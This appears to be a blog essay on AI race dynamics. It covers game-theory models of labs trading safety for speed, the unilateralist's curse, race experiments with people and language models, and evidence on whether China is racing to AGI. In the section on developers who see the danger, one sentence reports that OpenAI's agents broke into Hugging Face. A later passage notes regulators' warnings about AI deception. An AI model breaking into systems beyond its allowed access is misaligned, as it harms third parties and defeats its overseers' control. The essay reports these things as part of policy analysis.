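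Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions.

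Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Then all the teams choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

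s = µ/(e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three, 75 per cent with four and 80 per cent with five. A team in a crowded field will probably lose if it stays careful, so it has less to lose by gambling.

Hostility matters as much as the number of teams. If hostility, e, falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and four teams run a 50 per cent risk instead of 75. Bessent's warnings about a Chinese victory imply an e close to 1. In this model, a disaster is more likely if both sides see a rival's victory that way, even if neither changes its plans in any other way.

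Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks with safety. If they know everyone's, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. When the leader is ahead by ∆, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least ∆ lower, which isn't worth doing as long as the leader's safety is no higher than ∆/e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore chooses a safety of 0.2 if e is 1, and 0.4 if e is 0.5. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, either kind of knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent.

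This partly supports Plan C, since a leader is more cautious when its lead is longer. But a leader that knows a rival is just behind is hardly cautious at all.

These results have exceptions. When the teams aren't very hostile and skill matters little, it can be safer for them to know everybody's capability than only their own. More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. That might reassure a newcomer to a fairly safe race, but people who say "better us than them" usually think the race is dangerous.

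### When any lab can cause the disaster

Gan assumes that any lab can cause a catastrophe during the race, and that it would destroy what every lab has at stake. The danger comes partly from having powerful models and partly from training stronger ones. Safety research continues throughout, so slower labs know more about safety by the time they reach the most dangerous stage, but they also spend more months exposed to the danger. In the main version of the model, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra exposure raises it.

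To see why the labs still hurry, consider what each would need in return for another month of delay. Gan adds up the monthly hazard rates over the whole period, so that a total of 0.12 means about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. If three labs chose a common pace to maximise their joint profits, they would accept another month whenever it lowered this total by 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab deciding alone ignores the losses its speed may cause the other two, so it asks for three times as much. It also fears losing the commercial prize, which adds another 0.075. Altogether it needs

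N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

where N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, π the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ the value of a head start. (A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5.) A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month of its time as the three would demand together. The figure is 0.050 with two labs and 0.106 with four.

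At the 18-month pace described earlier, the three racing labs have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four. If the three labs followed a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent.

Gan also works out what happens if only one of the three labs slows down. All three begin by using 50 per cent of their computing power for research.

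| Share of computing the restrained lab spends on research | Share its rivals then choose | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 per cent | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 44 per cent | 65 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 46 per cent | 68 per cent | 52 per cent |

In the model, one lab's restraint achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what a common rule would. This is a strong argument for a common rule but a weaker one against stopping alone, because a lab that almost stops its research still lowers the risk by 18 points. If the model were right, Kaplan would be wrong that a pause by Anthropic "wouldn't actually help anyone".

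However, Gan took both the 75 per cent and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project as scenario inputs, and fitted κ to an assumed research share of 50 per cent. The model therefore shows how strong the competition for the prize would have to be to explain the assumed pace, and what a common rule would change if the other assumptions were true, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the race is. Gan's working paper dates from November 2026, so other economists have had little time to check it.

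The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 4 per cent, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed research share, because they would race harder than that even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent. Gan answers that a full-speed race should be more dangerous than the average future, which seems fair, but doesn't show how much more.

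Gan also tests whether devoting more computing to safety would solve the problem. If every lab has to put 25 per cent of its computing into safety instead of 5, the racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The risk falls to 54 per cent, but it would be 4 per cent if a common rule also limited research. Real labs need customers and wouldn't go that far. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits and controls but doesn't limit speed, would remove much of the pressure to race.

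Open publication does better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so a lab would weigh all the danger it added against the earlier date. But this works only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and a lab that hides some of its research has a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Gan leaves this out, and American officials would object to it.

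### Dividing an industry among more firms

In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead considers what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, which each firm divides between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts more of the pool to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of "doom" when it arrives goes up. A newcomer can therefore make the race more dangerous even if it takes all its chips and researchers from existing labs.

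They also find that firms keep racing when their number exceeds a critical level, even though reaching AGI then has negative expected value for them. Below that level, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

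An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and a disaster costs every firm 100. If your firm stays out, a rival will build AGI with a 60 per cent risk of disaster, so you expect to lose 60. If you join, both firms hurry and the risk rises to 65 per cent, but you have an even chance of winning. Your expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.35 × 100 − 0.65 × 100 = −47.5, so joining is better for you than staying out. Yet at that level of risk even a firm certain of winning would expect to lose 30, and both firms would be better off if neither built AGI.

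Here "someone else will build it" is true, and it gives the firm a sound selfish reason to join. But by joining, the firm makes a disaster five percentage points more likely for everyone else. It can't claim a duty to join on these grounds unless it is safer than its rival by enough to offset that increase.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about firms deciding when to deploy AGI. Tan argues that the race will stop only if firms have to bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile. That liability would be hard to impose after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a government would probably have to collect the money beforehand.

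In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A developer could use this to defend a race between two or three rich labs, but the defence wouldn't suit a lab that chose to become the fourth, because its entry added to the number of firms.

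### Races with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 online recruits from 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. The player in front at the end won a prize worth 100 units.

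A winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything, including the prize. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60, but found no significant difference. A separate test of the players' willingness to take risks also didn't predict how they would play.

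They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their rivals. Among people who had just played Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Being ahead also seemed to make people more careful. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This second result is fragile, because it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices.

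The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads. But the researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the patterns may not be causal. Han also had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. More importantly, every race had two players, and an accident hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a third player joins, or whether people take more risks when others share the harm.

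In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and also ran races with three, four and five players. Over the first five rounds of the two-player game, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often of the models, at 17 per cent of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, at 83 per cent. Human players chose it 56 per cent of the time.

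Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Instructions that gave a model a very bold personality instead of a very cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 points. These results may matter to people who want to use language models as stand-ins for companies, but they are very weak evidence about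 how a real competitor affects caution.

### Haste in structural biology

Real competition among scientists provides better evidence than the laboratory game. Structural biologists compete to be the first to work out and publish the shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competition in *Race to the Bottom*, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

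A scientist who keeps working on a structure will improve it, but a rival may publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush these projects most and do them worst. As predicted, the structures in their data that had looked more promising beforehand drew more competition, took less time and were of lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

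Promising structures might be lower in quality simply because they are harder to work out. To check this, the researchers looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The pattern was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the drop in quality.

This is the strongest field evidence here that competition makes careful people hurry. It suggests that AGI developers would be especially likely to rush, since AGI is perhaps the most valuable project anyone has attempted. It doesn't show how much one extra lab matters. Biologists can also correct a bad structure later, so they have less reason to hold back than a developer who fears killing everyone. But the scientists in the same field who were paid differently seem to have rushed less, so a careful newcomer is more likely to stay careful if its income doesn't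 depend on being first. Anthropic's income mostly depends on being first, or at least on staying close to the front.

### What a careful newcomer has to offset

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same preferences, so they don't consider a newcomer determined to be safer than the rest, but their model can be extended to include one. If there are three teams that don't know anyone's capability, and µ and e equal 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.33 and the risk of disaster is 66.7 per cent. A fourth team then joins and commits to being 20 points safer than its rivals.

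The newcomer's caution slows it down, so it wins only 10 per cent of the time instead of 25. Those wins lower the overall risk by two points. But the other teams are now less likely to win, which gives them less reason to protect a victory, and they cut their safety from 0.33 to 0.30. That raises the risk by 3.4 points. Overall, the risk rises to 68 per cent, even though the newcomer is much safer than the other teams and keeps its promise.

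To leave the overall risk unchanged, the newcomer would need a 35 per cent risk of disaster, 33 points below its rivals' 68 per cent. It would then win only one race in twenty. Even at the best level of caution it could choose, it would lower the overall risk by less than 0.3 of a percentage point. These figures depend on the assumption that being safer always means being slower. A newcomer whose better ideas made it safer without slowing it down would do considerably more good, and more still if it shared those ideas with its rivals.

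The newcomer could also change how its rivals feel about losing. If the fourth team's arrival lowered everyone's enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 67 to 50 per cent even if the newcomer were no safer than the others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams to reduce enmity. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival would have had a similar effect if rivals had believed it and made the same promise.

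Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters "in some environments". The Harris School of Public Policy describes a government-sponsored developer that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more careful. This finding is the best theoretical support for joining a race to make it safer. But a public project doesn't need to win customers or reassure investors, so a private lab can't assume that its own entry would have the same effect.

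In practice, k could be positive or negative. Anthropic may have hurried the release of ChatGPT, but it also seems to have led rivals to adopt safety policies. If a newcomer wins a quarter of the time and makes its rivals two points safer, this effect alone lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points, which is worth three months of delay at the rate used here. If it makes them two points more dangerous, it needs a six-point safety advantage of its own to offset the added risk, before counting any effect on the date.

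## The unilateralist's curse and the premise of many actors

A lab can make its rivals less careful by competing with them. But even without competition, one of several labs could build something disastrous, because they disagree about how dangerous it is and only one has to underestimate the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many actors can each do something alone, it tends to happen too often, because the outcome depends on the judgment of the most optimistic actor.

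"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although plenty of people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Although others had held back, his decision alone was enough to introduce the rabbits, which multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

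### One mistake is enough

In the model, N actors each decide whether to take the same action. None of them knows its true value, V, which is the same whoever takes it. Each actor estimates V with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. All the actors want what is best for everyone, and none is biased towards acting.

Suppose the action is harmful, and each actor independently has a chance p of misjudging it as good. Nobody acts only if all N actors judge correctly, so the chance that somebody acts is

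1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of taking the harmful action, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent with five actors and 65 per cent with ten. The risk rises even though no actor has become less competent or less well-meaning.

One actor wrongly going ahead is enough to cause harm, but a good project is lost only if every actor wrongly rejects it. If each of five actors has an independent 10 per cent chance of making that mistake, all five will reject the project only once in 100,000 times.

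The value of p depends on how harmful the action is compared with the typical error in judging it. If errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), p is 16 per cent and four actors have about an even chance of producing a disaster between them. If the harm is twice as large, p falls to about 2 per cent and the chance of disaster to 9 per cent. The curse is therefore worst for actions that are moderately harmful or very hard to assess. AGI is hard to assess, since well-informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from a few per cent to well over half.

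These figures hold only if the actors make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and run similar tests, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If they always judged alike, the risk would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, the risk would be 25 per cent with five developers and 38 per cent with ten.

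Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that 90 per cent of a population get their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Acting on that opinion means following one person, even though it looks like following a broad consensus. Similarly, if five labs use the same test and all conclude that a model is safe, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to five.

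### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

Actors can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This would be the best solution if it always worked, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as it would be for scientists who had accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their results to themselves.

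An actor can instead allow for the number of others who could act by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before going ahead. In the paper's example, where errors in the estimates are about as large as the real differences between projects, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and if there are four, only if it is at least as large as the typical error. The actors can do this without talking to each other, but they need to know roughly how many of them there are.

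Or an actor can keep its own opinion and let a group or institution decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a silly rule helps. If only the tallest of the five may decide, the harmful action happens 10 per cent of the time instead of 41. A majority vote does much better, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. (If they judge alike half the time, the figure is about 5 per cent.)

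Scientists have done something like this. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar Conference agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should vote on AGI is harder. A vote among those able to build it would leave out everyone who thought it a bad idea and therefore never acquired the chips and staff, so the voters would lean towards building. It would also leave out the billions of people the result would affect. Deferring to national laws doesn't solve this, because the most optimistic country would then decide for the rest.

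Conformity can also help the wrong group cooperate. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives the example of mafia bosses who keep a cartel together because none of them leaves on his own judgement. An agreement among AI companies would deserve more deference if people outside the industry had a say in it.

### Why the others are holding back

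Developers often argue that because many companies could build AGI, their own restraint would achieve nothing, so they may as well build it. But the unilateralist's curse makes the number of capable companies a reason for restraint. If many companies could build AGI and have decided not to, a developer inclined to go ahead should suspect that it is merely the most optimistic of them.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, explains the reasoning with Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 result about voting. An actor that cares only about the outcome can ignore the cases in which somebody else acts, because its own choice then makes no difference. It should therefore assume that nobody else will act, and ask what the others must have seen to make them hold back.

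Suppose five developers independently judge whether AGI would be good or bad. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and the two outcomes were equally likely before any of them looked into it. A developer that concludes AGI would be good should, on its own evidence, be 90 per cent confident. If it then learns that the other four could also build AGI and all judged it bad, the chance that it is right falls to 1 in 730.

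The developer's confidence should fall this far only if all four held back because they judged AGI harmful. If all four lacked the chips, their inaction is no evidence about AGI, and the developer can remain 90 per cent confident. If one judged AGI harmful and the other three lacked chips, the developer's confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If two judged it harmful and the other two lacked chips, it should fall to 10 per cent.

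If others will build AGI whatever this developer does, its choice doesn't determine whether AGI exists. "Someone else will" is then a good answer to the charge that the developer is unleashing something the world would otherwise have avoided. But the developer still needs to be safer than the others to have a reason to build, and that means dropping the model's assumption that AGI's value is the same whoever builds it.

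A developer usually doesn't know which situation it is in. Let a be the chance that others will build AGI anyway. In the earlier example, joining a race that is already certain lowers the risk of disaster by two percentage points. But if nobody else would have built AGI, this developer creates a 20 per cent risk where there was none. Leaving aside the effect on the date and the benefits of AGI, building lowers the expected risk only if

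a × 2 > (1 − a) × 20

which requires a to be above 91 per cent. A developer who is 80 per cent sure that someone else will build it might feel entitled to go ahead, but on these numbers it would raise the risk by 2.4 points.

The curse also applies to beliefs about rivals, so a race can begin even if everyone involved is sincere. A developer may go ahead because it underestimates the danger or because it overestimates how likely others are to build. Suppose none of five labs would start building advanced AI unless it thought another was about to, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking so. The chance that at least one starts is again 41 per cent, and once one does, the others are right to believe that someone else is building it.

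The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that other scientists kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this set off Britain's bomb project, and Rotblat later thought he had overestimated the German threat. He had no interest in a prize, and changed his mind because he feared what others would do.

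### Developers who see the danger

AI developers aren't purely altruistic, and some build while saying the danger is real. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but other developers with similar doubts could keep building for fear of falling behind.

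Competitive pressure makes it harder to infer what developers believe from what they do. *What if we just didn’t build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that everyone might privately agree it is madness to race without strong safety guarantees, yet nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others go ahead. If so, five labs could all be building AGI while worried about its safety, and it would be a mistake to count them as five votes that it is safe.

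In the notes to the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that self-interested actors can go wrong in two ways. An actor may overestimate what it will gain, or it may judge its gain correctly but harm everyone else in getting it. Humility about one's estimates helps only with the first problem.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows that the size of the danger may matter little to such actors. A catastrophe would ruin every player no matter who caused it, so making it worse lowers the value of going first and of letting a rival go first by the same amount, leaving the prize as the only difference between the two options.

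Tan's result depends on the premise that someone else will do it anyway. If our waiting could persuade the rival to wait, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the players choose before the race begins and would lose more from misalignment than they would gain from being first. Tan thinks restraint is no longer stable once the race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate.

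In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, but maintained that it couldn't pause alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* notes that many people dismissed this as lip service, but finds it plausible. If Anthropic is right that other developers would continue regardless, its decision to keep building isn't an instance of the unilateralist's curse. But it can't know that they would continue until somebody makes them a credible offer to stop.

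### After the first developer moves

The actors in the basic model decide without seeing what the others do, whereas AI developers watch each other closely. This ought to help, because if four labs announce that they have decided against a training run because it is too dangerous, the fifth gets a warning that actors in the model don't. But watching rivals can also mislead a lab, which may see them building and assume they have checked that it is safe. Each lab could then be reassured by the others even though none has good evidence of safety.

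The order of decisions also matters. Suppose five labs have each finished a similar dangerous model, and four decide not to release theirs. The fifth judges its model safe and starts selling it. The other four can no longer keep these abilities from the public, and they are losing customers. The clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies that let them respond to a less careful rival might also apply. So the four release their models too, and each can truthfully say that its release adds only a little to the danger.

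The fact that everyone is building something now is weak evidence that everyone would have built it if the first builder had waited. Suppose one lab mistakenly decides to build a dangerous product, and four others follow only because it did. A year later, an observer would see five companies selling the same product and might well conclude that it had always been inevitable.

A sequence of decisions is less dangerous if the first mistake shows up quickly and someone can reverse it. The other four labs could then learn from the fifth's mistake. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder in such cases, although people may still waste resources undoing mistakes or fight over whether to undo them. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

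### When one actor can block something good

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that the curse also works in reverse. If one refusal is enough to stop something, the most pessimistic actor decides the outcome. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed in the underworld. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has similar power when it vetoes a resolution.

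An AI pause that needs every developer's consent can be blocked by one developer's mistake. If the pause would be good and each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as bad, it fails 41 per cent of the time, even if no developer considers its own profits. An agreement that takes effect when four of the five have signed would fail only 8 per cent of the time, but it would have to be worth having even if one developer stayed out.

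A single developer that stops is not blocking AGI in this sense, because the others remain free to build it. But if a government with the power to stop every developer misjudged a safe and useful system as dangerous, its mistake alone would be enough to deprive people of the benefits.

### Disputes over the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics but points out that the result depends on actors naively following their own impressions, which sensible actors wouldn't do. They can't all hold back either. If everyone always did, inaction would no longer be evidence of doubt, and each actor would again have a reason to trust its own judgement. The stable solution is for each actor to go ahead on a favourable impression only some of the time.

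Suppose there are 15 actors, each right 75 per cent of the time. Under the naive rule, each actor who judges the action good takes it, and a harmful action would go ahead in 99 per cent of cases. Under the more careful rule, each actor who judges it good takes it only about 15 per cent of the time. This lowers the figure to about 43 per cent, but the group would also miss a good action 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake in less than 2 per cent of cases. The post presents this as a clarification of the original paper, which already discusses how rational actors could avoid the curse. The post is more optimistic than Bostrom and colleagues that real people and firms reason this way, and cites a study of federal auctions in which firms did so impressively well.

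*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more critical. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that society already discourages dissent through loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It concludes that people who want to stop something should point to the specific harms it would cause.

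The unilateralist's curse gives a developer a reason to doubt its own judgement, but it doesn't show that AGI is harmful. If AGI is good, having many possible builders makes it more likely that people will get the benefits.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done more harm than good in the past. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. In the 2013 version, they add that humanity may have been lucky, and that science may in effect have been one large bet that happened to pay off.

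Some replies to the critical post say that technology has changed the stakes. One commenter argues that if the machine gun's inventor hadn't invented it, someone else would have done so slightly later, whereas some inventions now could "end the whole game". The commenter accepts the developers' premise that inventors were often replaceable, but thinks this no longer excuses them. A long record of bold inventors doing little lasting damage is weak evidence about an invention that could do irreversible damage the first time.

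Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if other researchers would have been more cautious, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Many entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and a market economy benefits from the few that work.

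Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he said future AI fits all three descriptions. Governments have passed some AI laws since then, but developers still don't have to pass anything like a drug trial before they begin training the most advanced systems.

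## Whether China is racing, and what arriving first would give

Many American officials believe China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first, and some believe the winner could dominate everyone else. If either belief is wrong, the United States has much less reason to hurry.

China's government clearly wants to lead the world in AI, and there is growing evidence that Chinese companies want to build AGI. There is much less evidence that the government is organising its effort around reaching AGI before the United States, which is what racing would mean.

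### Plans, money and factories

China's 15th Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), from Chinese state media, lists industries that the Communist Party's Central Committee wanted the plan to promote, including quantum technology, biomanufacturing, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and "embodied" AI, which mostly means robots. AGI isn't on that list. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* reports that the government says it will explore paths towards AGI, but as one aim among many, alongside AI agents and wider use of AI in industry. If the government expected AGI to decide its survival, it would probably say more about it.

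The government also spreads its money widely. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. In 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more. American private investment in AI reached $285 billion in 2025 alone. None of these figures separates frontier models from the rest of AI, so they can't show how much anyone is spending to reach AGI. At a technology park outside Beijing with hundreds of companies, the local government gives away computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. That may help create many AI businesses, but a race to AGI would need most of the chips in a few large projects.

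Much of the demand is practical. China's population is shrinking and ageing, so the government wants robots to replace retiring workers and AI to bring specialist medical care to poor rural areas. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on uses of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to this policy and partly to the constraints on their industry. Companies that can't buy enough chips may concentrate on applications even if they would rather build AGI.

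### Signs of a change in 2026

In January 2026 Xi Jinping told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and called for a "whole-of-nation" effort, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. He also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which had previously left computing power unused. A month later he said China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major projects. A state with that ability could switch fairly quickly from spreading AI through industry to racing for AGI.

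Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, from September 2026, provides the strongest evidence that China is already competing as hard as it can. It reports an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who described AI as the main battleground in China's rivalry with the United States. It concludes that the people building and regulating China's leading models don't intend to slow down.

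Some engineers at top Chinese labs told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant, because they still trailed American labs by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that American researchers "may see more dangerous things" because their models are further ahead. If that explains why researchers in Chinese labs are calm, they might not stay calm once their labs catch up.

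Chinese regulators do acknowledge the danger. In the 2025 version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, they warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control, and in the 2026 update they added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. China has also agreed to a dialogue with Washington on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But warnings and talks don't limit what anyone trains. The rules that Chinese companies have to follow include censoring their chatbots, which slows product releases more than research.

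The language changed again in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

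The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet believe in superintelligence. The claim about dominating the world depends mostly on superintelligence. A company that expects AGI to be a very useful product wants it early, as it would any good product, but has no reason to think that coming second would be fatal. Officials who come to believe in an intelligence explosion would have new reasons both to race and to want everyone to stop.

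### The case that China isn't racing yet

In October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see no obvious sign in what China publicly says or does that it is trying to get there before the United States, and they see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

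Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had pointed to similar signs in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models had open weights.

Open weights seem like the best of these signs, though they would be much better evidence if a Chinese company took the lead and still published them. A country hoping to dominate its rivals wouldn't give them its most powerful technology, but Chinese companies have mostly published models that American ones had already surpassed, which gives away little and wins customers. Low government spending is weaker evidence, because private companies can race with their own money. The two papers share two authors and rely on the same research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their findings aren't independent.

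Still, their conclusion fits the evidence up to October better than the claim that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence. The November statements are a good reason to keep checking, because they suggest that Chinese officials and labs are taking very powerful AI more seriously. They do not suggest that the government has decided to try to build it first.

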